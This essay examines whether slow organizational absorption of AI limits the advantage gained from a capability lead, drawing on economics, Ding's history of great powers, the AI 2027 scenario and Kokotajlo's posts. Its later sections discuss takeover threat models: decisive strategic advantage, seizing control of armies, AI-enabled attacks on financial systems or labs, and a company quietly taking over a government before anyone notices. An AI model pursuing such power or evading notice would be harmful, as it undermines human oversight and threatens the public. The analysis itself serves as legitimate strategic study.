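# Organizational absorption speed and the advantage from a lead in AI capability

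## What it means for a firm to absorb a technology

Organizational absorption is the work of changing a firm's tasks, staffing, processes and products so that it benefits from a new technology. Economists and management scholars studied this long before the current wave of AI, largely because the gains from major inventions tended to arrive years after the inventions. Absorption bears on the common expectation that whoever has the best AI model first will gain a permanent lead.

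An insurance company might get a much better AI model six months before its rivals. The model can read a claim, question the claimant and draft a decision. But the company built its departments, software and legal checks around people doing those things, and rebuilding them will take three years. When the rivals get the same model, the insurer is a sixth of the way through the rebuilding. It has saved some money on work that staff could hand over at once, and it has learned a few things. The value of its lead also depends on what else it has gained and whether the rivals can undo it.

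A firm's capability lead is how long it has a given level of AI capability before its rivals do. The insurer's lead is six months. A customer might have such a lead because it got early access to a model. An AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) might have one because it keeps its best model in-house for a while.

Absorption is different from invention, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the making of the technology. Adoption is a firm's first acquisition or use of it, which for an AI model can take an afternoon. Absorption is the reorganizing described above, and absorption time is how long a firm takes, after getting the technology, to realize most of the gain. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms, industries or countries. A survey in which most firms report using AI measures adoption and diffusion, and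 hardly any of those firms may have changed how they work.

### Adoption without absorption

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at firms in this state. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an early AI assistant that puts a language model inside email, documents and video meetings. Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% cut. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings, and workers did not take on more documents.

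Workers can change how they handle their own email, but shortening or dropping a meeting takes agreement from everyone who attends. Dillon and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the difference between email and meetings. The time saved on email is about 9% of a 40-hour week, which benefits the worker but does not transform the firm.

The experiment provides limited evidence about absorption. Microsoft capped each firm at 300 licences, so the typical participant had one close colleague with the tool, and almost no company at the time had a plan for reorganizing around it. The models were also far weaker than today's. The result is a clear example of adoption without absorption, but it doesn't show how long absorption would have taken if the firms had tried. The data hint that the employer matters a lot. Workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at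 another, and a worker's firm explained about twice as much of the variation in use as the worker's earlier habits did.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a more recent paper on ChatGPT in companies, makes the same distinction. According to the paper, a firm that has access still has to find valuable uses, get workers to adopt them and fit the tool into existing workflows. Rapid adoption therefore doesn't indicate an immediate jump in productivity.

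### The bottleneck rule

Simple arithmetic accounts for a good part of the gap between an impressive tool and an unimpressive result. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes half of it ten times faster. Five hours shrink to half an hour. The other five hours stay as they were, so the job now takes 5.5 hours and the whole is only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

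speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

which in this case is 1/(0.5 + 0.05). Even an infinitely fast tool could not push the figure past 1/(1 − *f*), here 2. The formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described the gain from adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with AI agents in place of the processors and human thinking about unfamiliar problems as the part that does not speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a harsher case from chip design: if generating a candidate design takes a fifth of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.235.

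| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share 10× faster | 100× faster | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |

For a firm in the second row, making the tool another ten times faster increases speed by about 9%. Reorganizing so that AI covers 80% of the job roughly doubles the speed, even if the tool doesn't improve. Much of absorption consists of increasing the share of the job that AI covers, by changing who approves what, which checks happen and in what order.

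However, a better model can also move a firm down the table if it can do steps that the old one could not. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that the relevant share in its own example changes once AI agents also speed up specification, debugging and verification. Much of the disagreement about AI and absorption is about how far better models will raise that share without help from the organization.

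The rule also assumes that steps follow one another and that the amount of work is fixed. In practice, steps often run in parallel, and speeding up one that nobody is waiting for saves no time overall. A firm may also prefer to do more work rather than finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law to argue that with cheap agents, a firm can take on many more routine problems in the same time, even if each hard problem takes as long as before.

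### What a general-purpose technology needs from its users

The technologies with the longest absorption times tend to be general-purpose technologies. These have many uses, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, take over a list of four criteria from the economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw:

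- wide scope for improvement
- a broad range of uses
- potential for use in many products and processes
- strong complementarities with other technologies, existing or potential

Lists of this kind include steam, electricity, the internet, lasers and the factory system. David and Wright worry that the lists have grown too long to mean much.

The last criterion matters most here, because a general-purpose technology opens opportunities but leaves users to work out how to exploit them. To get a return from the technology, they need to make complementary investments in training, new processes, data and organization. For the insurer, this means cleaning up decades of claims records, teaching adjusters to supervise a model, and agreeing with the lawyers on which decisions need a human signature. A firm can skip these investments and add the technology to its old way of working, as many American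 factories did when they attached electric motors to their existing equipment.

The changes a firm must make to benefit from AI may cost less than those electricity required. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, accepts that the largest gains usually come from reorganizing production, but notes that trying out a new workflow with AI agents costs little compared with redesigning a plant. That seems right for experiments, but it is less clear that moving a whole insurer onto the chosen workflow would also be cheap by comparison.

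Economists usually look for the payoff in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs, mainly labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a US government handbook, calculates its growth by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of costs, from the growth of output. If output grows by 4%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour accounts for 60% of costs and capital for 40%, then total factor productivity has grown by 4 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.2%. This remainder includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology, so it is only a rough measure of technology's contribution. It also counts only measured inputs. When a firm pulls its best people off their usual work to redesign a process, its measured productivity falls at first and rises later, a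 pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

### Absorptive capacity

Firms differ in how well they absorb new technology, and the classic account of why is Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Personal computers also spread faster at first among firms and consumers with experience of larger machines.

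A firm's capacity to absorb a technology is more than the sum of what its employees know. The people who first encounter new knowledge must pass it to the unit that can use it, and the people in that unit need enough background to understand it. Cohen and Levinthal therefore doubted that a firm could simply buy this capacity by hiring experts or consultants. Newcomers who know the technology still have to learn the firm's routines, its odd requirements and whom to ask, which they can do only by working there.

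Learning about a field also makes it easier for a firm to learn more and to judge which developments matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field finds it increasingly hard to catch up, and may not notice that it needs to. Cohen and Levinthal called the extreme case "lockout", in which a firm never assimilates new knowledge in the field, however valuable that knowledge is.

Their evidence is suggestive but indirect. If firms do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where learning is harder, and data on more than 1,300 lines of business largely fit that prediction. The test concerns research budgets, so it doesn't estimate how many months a better-prepared firm saves.

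The theory implies that the insurer's six-month lead could grow, because what it learns in those months makes the next model easier to absorb. But its rivals have presumably been using the previous model, and much of what they learned from it will carry over, so lockout is a much greater threat to a firm that has not used AI at all than to one that is half a year behind.

### Two meanings of decisive advantage

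A decisive advantage is one that rivals cannot reverse even after they obtain the same technology. In commerce, this is a market position. The insurer, for example, may have used its six months to sign the most profitable customers to long contracts, and the rivals' new model does not bring those customers back. Cohen and Levinthal describe a similar case, in which knowledge that leaks from one firm to another is worth nothing to the recipient if the first firm has already exploited a first-mover advantage. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) instead attributes lasting advantage to how well a firm transforms itself, because access to generative AI is now so widespread. That reasoning is sound for tools that everyone can buy. During a capability lead, rivals cannot yet buy the tool, and it is an open question whether the leader can transform itself quickly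 enough to benefit.

The strategic sense is much more demanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages enough for complete world domination. The threshold depends on the opposition. As Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) note in a short encyclopedia entry, a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

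Evidence about markets does not apply to this second sense, partly because a firm could win its market and still fall far short of it. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the team would still produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

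Slow absorption is also little reassurance, because a strategic advantage may not require a productive, well-reorganized firm. Christiano was answering a participant who had argued that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it controlled a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Another participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down large empires, though others objected that the conquests depended heavily on disease and local allies.

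The bottleneck rule works differently when the aim is harm. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." People now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because a human still has to decide what to compute. An economy has to automate the vast majority of its weak links to get the large economic gains, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The three years that the insurer needs to rebuild its claims department therefore don't indicate how long such an attack would take.

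## The case that slow absorption limits a lead

The best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that a better model affects the economy only after companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt, and that there is a limit to how fast each step can happen.

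### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from AI for each stage. The last column of the table draws on his later writing with Kapoor.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
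| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor | The gap between a capable model and a useful product |
| Early adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalization | Changes that many people must agree on |

Adaptation includes both absorption and changes outside the firm. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how fast adaptation will happen. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out, the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work, which depends on context.

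*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a reply to critics, treats adaptation as the most uncertain stage. Users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Reforming an institution takes coordination, which may not come for decades. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are plain. Safety also slows adaptation. Doctors who use AI to transcribe their notes will not hand their decisions to a chatbot, because of malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

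Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, in the workflows they have studied, AI tends to speed up the parts that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. In terms of the bottleneck rule, AI speeds up only a small share of the job, and a better model does little to raise that share. If this is right, it is a strong reason to expect little from a short lead, because having the best model doesn't remove the outside constraints.

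Another of their points, about legal services, is less helpful to the case. They say competition there is so intense that gains from AI feed an arms race and produce little of value to society. That describes what happens once both sides have the tool. A law firm that gets it six months before its opponents has an advantage over them for those six months, whether or not society benefits.

### What the critics got them to concede

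The sharpest criticism came from Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limits they care about lie outside the AI. A system can't overcome a licensing rule or a hospital's approval process by improving its own design.

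They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, gave this concession more prominence. He said the framework holds unless and until there is such a discontinuity, though he doubted that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated in November the central claim that human and organizational change will hold back the transformation of society more than the pace of AI capabilities will. They also announced a research organization that will, among other things, gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

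Rapid progress in AI is not in itself evidence against this view. When the release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed people and some of them warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the two replied that these readers had misunderstood it, since its argument assumes that capabilities may keep advancing quickly. They said a breakthrough should therefore not count against it either. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core "almost tautological": benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and deployment takes time. This doesn't establish how much time, such as whether an insurer needs three years or three months to rebuild its claims department.

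### Ding's evidence from the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at the Elliott School in Washington whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, reached a related conclusion about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had looked for lessons for AI in three historical contests: the two industrial revolutions, and the rivalry between the United States and Japan in information technology. He thinks the countries that pulled ahead were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies. He said the evidence repeatedly went against what he calls leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by innovating first in the most important new industries.

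His account of the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a good test because the two theories favour different countries. Germany was very strong in two of the new industries, chemicals and electrical equipment, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. On the leading-sector theory, Germany was well placed to overtake Britain as the foremost economic power, but the United States did so instead. By 1914 American output per person had passed Britain's, while Germany's was still well below both.

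Ding's explanation is machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal precisely enough for parts to be interchangeable. British engineers had pioneered many of them, but American manufacturers used them most widely, from firearms to sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars. In Ding's view, the United States stood out for its broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers from colleges and technical schools and its common standards for things like screw threads, neither of which required it to have the best inventors.

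Other explanations fit the same facts. The United States also had a huge domestic market, abundant raw materials and expensive labour, which gave its manufacturers an unusually strong reason to mechanize. A single comparison of three countries can't separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of engineering education. But the case still counts against the idea that leadership in the most advanced industries determines which country ends up ahead.

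The case counts less clearly against lasting advantages in general. Britain and Germany could get machine tools, but the United States pulled ahead because it absorbed them more fully. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has similarly found that when a military innovation requires a demanding reorganization, imitators are slower to adopt it, which prolongs the advantage of those who manage it. The German dye makers' dominance didn't make Germany the leading economy, but it lasted for decades and was worth a great deal to them, and a firm that wants to win a market would be very happy with that result.

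### The argument in premises

Neither Ding's theory nor Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is mainly about the gap between one firm and its rivals. Applied to that gap, their ideas give an argument like this:

1. A firm gets most of the gain from a new AI capability only by reorganizing.
2. Reorganizing takes longer than a capability lead lasts.
3. Rivals obtain the same capability while the leader is still reorganizing.
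4. So the lead does not become a decisive advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend premise 1 with evidence from the long history of electric motors and computers. They also defend half of premise 2, that reorganizing is slow. But their estimate of "decades" is for society as a whole, including its slowest adopters, and comparing it with the length of a firm's lead is a further inference. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also argues that reorganizing is slow. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays the firm's argument that AI may accelerate its own improvement, but that this doesn't mean companies will deploy it at an accelerating rate, and that commentators have confused the two.

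Ding's work supports premise 3 at the level of countries. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolize a general-purpose technology such as AI. Ding is describing competition over decades, and a monopoly is very hard to keep for that long. His history can't settle whether a particular rival will get a particular model within six months.

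The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument because it doesn't follow from the three premises. Suppose the insurer, which has a six-month lead and needs three years to rebuild, would gain $10 million a month from the finished reorganization. Suppose also that the gain builds up steadily and that the rivals rebuild at the same pace once they get the model.

| Time needed to reorganize | Largest monthly gap between leader and rivals | How long that gap lasts | Total extra gain from the lead |
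|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $10 million | 3 months | $60 million |
| 36 months | $1.7 million | 30 months | $60 million |

The total is the same in both rows because the leader stays six months ahead of its rivals throughout. It therefore gets the equivalent of six months of the full gain, however long the reorganization takes. Slow absorption by itself spreads the benefit of a lead over a longer period without reducing it.

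The size of the monthly lead still matters a good deal. An insurer that is $10 million a month ahead might cut its prices so far that rivals lose their best customers before they can respond, while one that is $1.7 million ahead probably can't. The slow case also gives rivals three years to copy what works, skip the leader's mistakes and finish in less time than the leader did, which would reduce the leader's total advantage. But a small gap that lasts 30 months gives the leader plenty of time to build up data, customers and experience.

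So the argument also has to assume that nothing the leader gains while only partly reorganized is both large and hard to reverse. That assumption is plausible for most firms that buy AI from a supplier. Neither Ding's history nor Narayanan and Kapoor's framework establishes it, and the American case is a reason for caution because the side that absorbed the technology better stayed ahead long after everyone had access to it.

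### Fast access and intensive use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. This is their answer to the many people who think the old delays no longer apply because generative AI reached its users much faster than earlier technologies did.

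They are especially scornful of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Several of the others are social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join. Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Two months is in any case too short for anyone to have reorganized their work. They also point out that ChatGPT took roughly another year to go from 100 to 200 million users, but that slowdown was temporary. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

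Their evidence on how intensively people use AI is better. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but they use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. These numbers are old by the standards of the field, but they fit the pattern of adoption without absorption.

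The most striking number in their reply may count against their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the mode automatically. Much of the delay had come from a menu that users ignored, and OpenAI fixed that with one product update. A product update can't speed up a hospital's approval process, but the episode suggests that some apparently slow human adjustment is due to poor product design, which can improve quickly.

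Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They don't discuss how it affects a firm with a lead. If a new model reaches every customer on the day of its release, the firm's rivals can begin to catch up that day, with no equipment to order or install. Fast access therefore weakens premise 2 a little and strengthens premise 3.

### One exceptionally fast firm

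Average absorption speed is weak evidence about who wins. If the typical firm takes three years to absorb a model and one firm takes three months, the typical firm's pace doesn't limit the fast one. The Copilot experiment hinted at large differences between firms. The fast firm may also be new, with no old departments to rebuild. New firms can change the economy by taking customers from old ones, even if the old ones never learn to use the technology. Economists call this Schumpeterian displacement, after Joseph Schumpeter.

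Narayanan and Kapoor's framework offers part of a reply, although they don't make it in these terms. Many of the limits they describe lie outside any one firm, so being fast internally helps only until a firm reaches a constraint it shares with everyone else. An airline that reorganized in a month would still depend on the same air traffic control system. A start-up insurer with no legacy software still needs licences, capital reserves and customers who trust it to pay claims in ten years, and it starts with fewer of these than the company it hopes to replace.

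This reply is persuasive for insurance, medicine and aviation, but much less so for software, where a firm can write, test and release a product largely on its own authority. For a lead to matter, the firm that absorbs AI quickly must also be the one that has the lead. That would be somewhat unlikely among ordinary customers, who mostly get new models at about the same time, but expected at an AI developer, which has its own models first and employs people whose main work is software and research. Narayanan said in his keynote that people in those two occupations had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising.

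## The case that AI removes or avoids the limit

People who expect a capability lead to matter don't usually deny that firms absorbed past technologies slowly, but they think AI is different for three reasons. An AI that works like a remote employee could fit into existing jobs, so a firm would have little to reorganize. A capable AI could also plan and carry out much of the reorganization itself. Finally, an AI developer could use its best model for its own research, which requires little cooperation from others, and sell the results later. People often treat these arguments as one, but only the argument about research describes an advantage that rivals don't also get as soon as they have the same model.

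### An AI that fits the existing job

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. This agent would join a company, learn the job as a new hire does, use the same software as everyone else and be able to work alone on a project for weeks. He compared the models of the time to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. Those models lacked background knowledge of the company, couldn't keep going on a long task and couldn't operate a computer.

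Aschenbrenner accepted that weaker models need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work on processes and infrastructure. But he thought the drop-in worker might arrive before firms had finished that work. Because it would need little absorbing, the economic gain would then come rather abruptly. The insurer would no longer need its three-year rebuilding, because the new model would take claims from the same queue as the adjusters, log in to the same old software and ask the same supervisor for approval.

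In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that slow diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make for models that can't yet do the work. He argued that an AI can read a company's whole message history in minutes, and that its copies can share what they know. An employer who has vetted one copy can take on more of the same, whereas every human applicant is a risk. Since firms go to the trouble of hiring people anyway, Patel argued, they would bring in AI at least as readily if it were as useful as an employee.

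Amodei said a sufficiently capable AI could do the job of one of Patel's video editors by using a computer screen to study past interviews, audience reactions and old edits, asking Patel and his staff questions, and then editing the video. Patel was sceptical because he had spent years trying to give simple text tasks to models and still hired people for them. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he had no way to coach it over several months. Amodei replied that coding agents work without such coaching because they can learn from the codebase most of what a new engineer picks up in six months. Patel doubted that the knowledge needed for many other jobs is written down like that.

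Patel's doubt seems right for insurance. Experienced adjusters know which garages inflate their bills, and much of that knowledge isn't in any file. Cohen and Levinthal made a similar point about outside experts. An AI could learn it by asking its colleagues. That might take weeks or months, but still far less than three years.

Another weakness of the comparison with hiring is that a firm hires people one at a time into a structure that already suits people. Replacing 300 adjusters at once raises questions about liability, appeals and supervision that hiring one more adjuster does not. Even in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), where a cheap AI remote worker goes on sale in July 2027, business is booming for consultants who help companies integrate AI.

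A model that is easy for the leader to absorb is also easy for its rivals to absorb. When both absorb models faster, the leader's advantage is larger but briefer, as in the insurer's case. Drop-in AI workers would therefore help a leader mainly if a few months of larger advantage were enough to win something lasting.

### An AI that carries out the reorganization

Aschenbrenner also expected automated AI engineers to solve the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything else. *AI 2027* gives a small fictional example of this. DeepCent, a Chinese company, steals an American model but has to run it on a mixture of inferior chips, which makes its software complicated and prone to failure. Fixing this mostly takes effort and testing, so DeepCent assigns the work to the stolen model. Within about a month, its systems run almost as efficiently as the American ones. Here the follower benefits,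 catching up sooner because the model helps with its own absorption.

A reorganization also includes work that is less like testing software. Amodei's examples of what slows a company down were change management, security permissions, and an old program that someone has to rewrite before the new system can run. He said the model can rewrite the program, but a person still has to tell it to. An AI can also draft new permissions, but somebody with authority has to grant them. Change management is largely getting people to agree to things, and an AI can advise and persuade them but can't agree on their behalf.

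The bottleneck rule shows roughly how much of the work AI would have to take over. If the steps in the insurer's 36-month rebuilding follow one another, and AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, the rebuilding takes about 17 months. For it to finish within the six-month lead, AI would have to speed up about 93% of the work at that rate, including much of what now happens in meetings.

### An AI developer that spends its lead on research

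The third argument concedes much more to people who think absorption is slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says sceptics have two kinds of bottleneck in mind: those that slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both hold, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, and the proceeds go into improving it again, over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the bottlenecks to AI progress, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same computers. According to Alexander, about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms.

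The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, uses each model to develop the next one, and keeps its best models in-house. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
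|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Useful coding assistant | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as top experts at designing and implementing experiments | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Better than the best human coders | 4× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | about 50× |

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.) does include bottlenecks inside the company. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster because coding no longer limits the research. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI coders don't increase, so the overall rate of progress only about doubles. The big acceleration comes later, when AI also takes over "research taste", the scenario's term for deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from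 them.

OpenBrain has some trouble absorbing its own models too. By June 2027 most of its staff can no longer contribute usefully, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. But the company can give a new model a research task without first persuading a customer or a regulator. It turns its lead into products only in July, when its American rivals release models close to the one it had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling a cheaper version of Agent-3, which is far better than anything those rivals have. The US Department of Defense has been buying OpenBrain's AI since late 2026, but its procurement process slows integration. In the scenario, then, absorption is fast inside the AI developer but slow outside it.

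Whether research can speed itself up like this is uncertain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later and more careful model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the one before. Each doubling needs more research effort because ideas get harder to find, but better research taste also gets more value from each experiment.

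As a made-up example, suppose each doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, while better taste makes the effort twice as productive. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the last (1.5/2). If the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third just under seven. If better taste makes effort only 1.2 times as productive, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and progress slows. Simulations with the model range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until the developer gets more computing power.

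### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since become much more confident that AI will take over AI research soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so to automate all white-collar work.

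The condition about a slowdown matters because the authors are calling for one. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, since they don't think companies are on track to make such a system safe.

Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They inferred from it that Anthropic is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this was less than 4%. They also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which had the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

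The group's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. The November post, written in a hurry, reached no strong conclusion about why the earlier model had been wrong. That is a good reason to treat the dates as very uncertain, though the evidence behind the latest change is recent and points towards faster research.

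In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the group compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which it later raised to about 75%. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, but revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. So in 2025 AI developers were ahead of the scenario in selling AI and behind it in using AI to speed up their own research, the reverse of what one would expect from the argument about research. By November 2026, however, the group thought the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

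The forecasts, even if right, cover only what AI will be able to do. If an AI could automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, the insurer would still have to adopt it in its claims department. The developer might also lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

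### Kokotajlo's argument from historical leads

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in his 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a lead of months might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for world domination. The post considered a world in which AI acts like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He thought that for much of history, a 30-year technological lead would not have been enough to take over the world, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it would have been. He inferred that the required lead shrinks in proportion as technological progress speeds up. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common today. He also thought the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping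 its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries, attracting talent and lobbying for rules that hold competitors back. The historical premise is plausible, but two broad judgements about the past aren't enough to show that the required lead shrinks in exact proportion.

Kokotajlo himself found a different flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 300 ideas its rivals lack. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rivals can come up with those 300 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 such ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

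He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, a strong wind is in effect pushing both cars, and the gap in time becomes much smaller. He said this brought him to "something close to the opposite conclusion", although one commenter thought the post's core claim survived. He still thought that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough.

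*AI 2027* avoids most of the wind by having OpenBrain do its research with models that nobody else is supposed to have. But in the car comparison, even perfect secrecy only keeps the time gap constant. In the scenario's August 2027, DeepCent is just two months behind, yet its AI speeds up research tenfold while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. The gap seems likely to widen mainly because DeepCent has far less computing power. On Kokotajlo's reasoning, a rival with as many chips as OpenBrain would stay the same number of months behind, though each month would make a bigger difference to what its AI could do.

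Some objections to the post concern what kind of organization has the lead. Paul Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of others and win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism rather than fighting it. This route makes the company's size less important, but it works only if nobody notices or stops the company in time.

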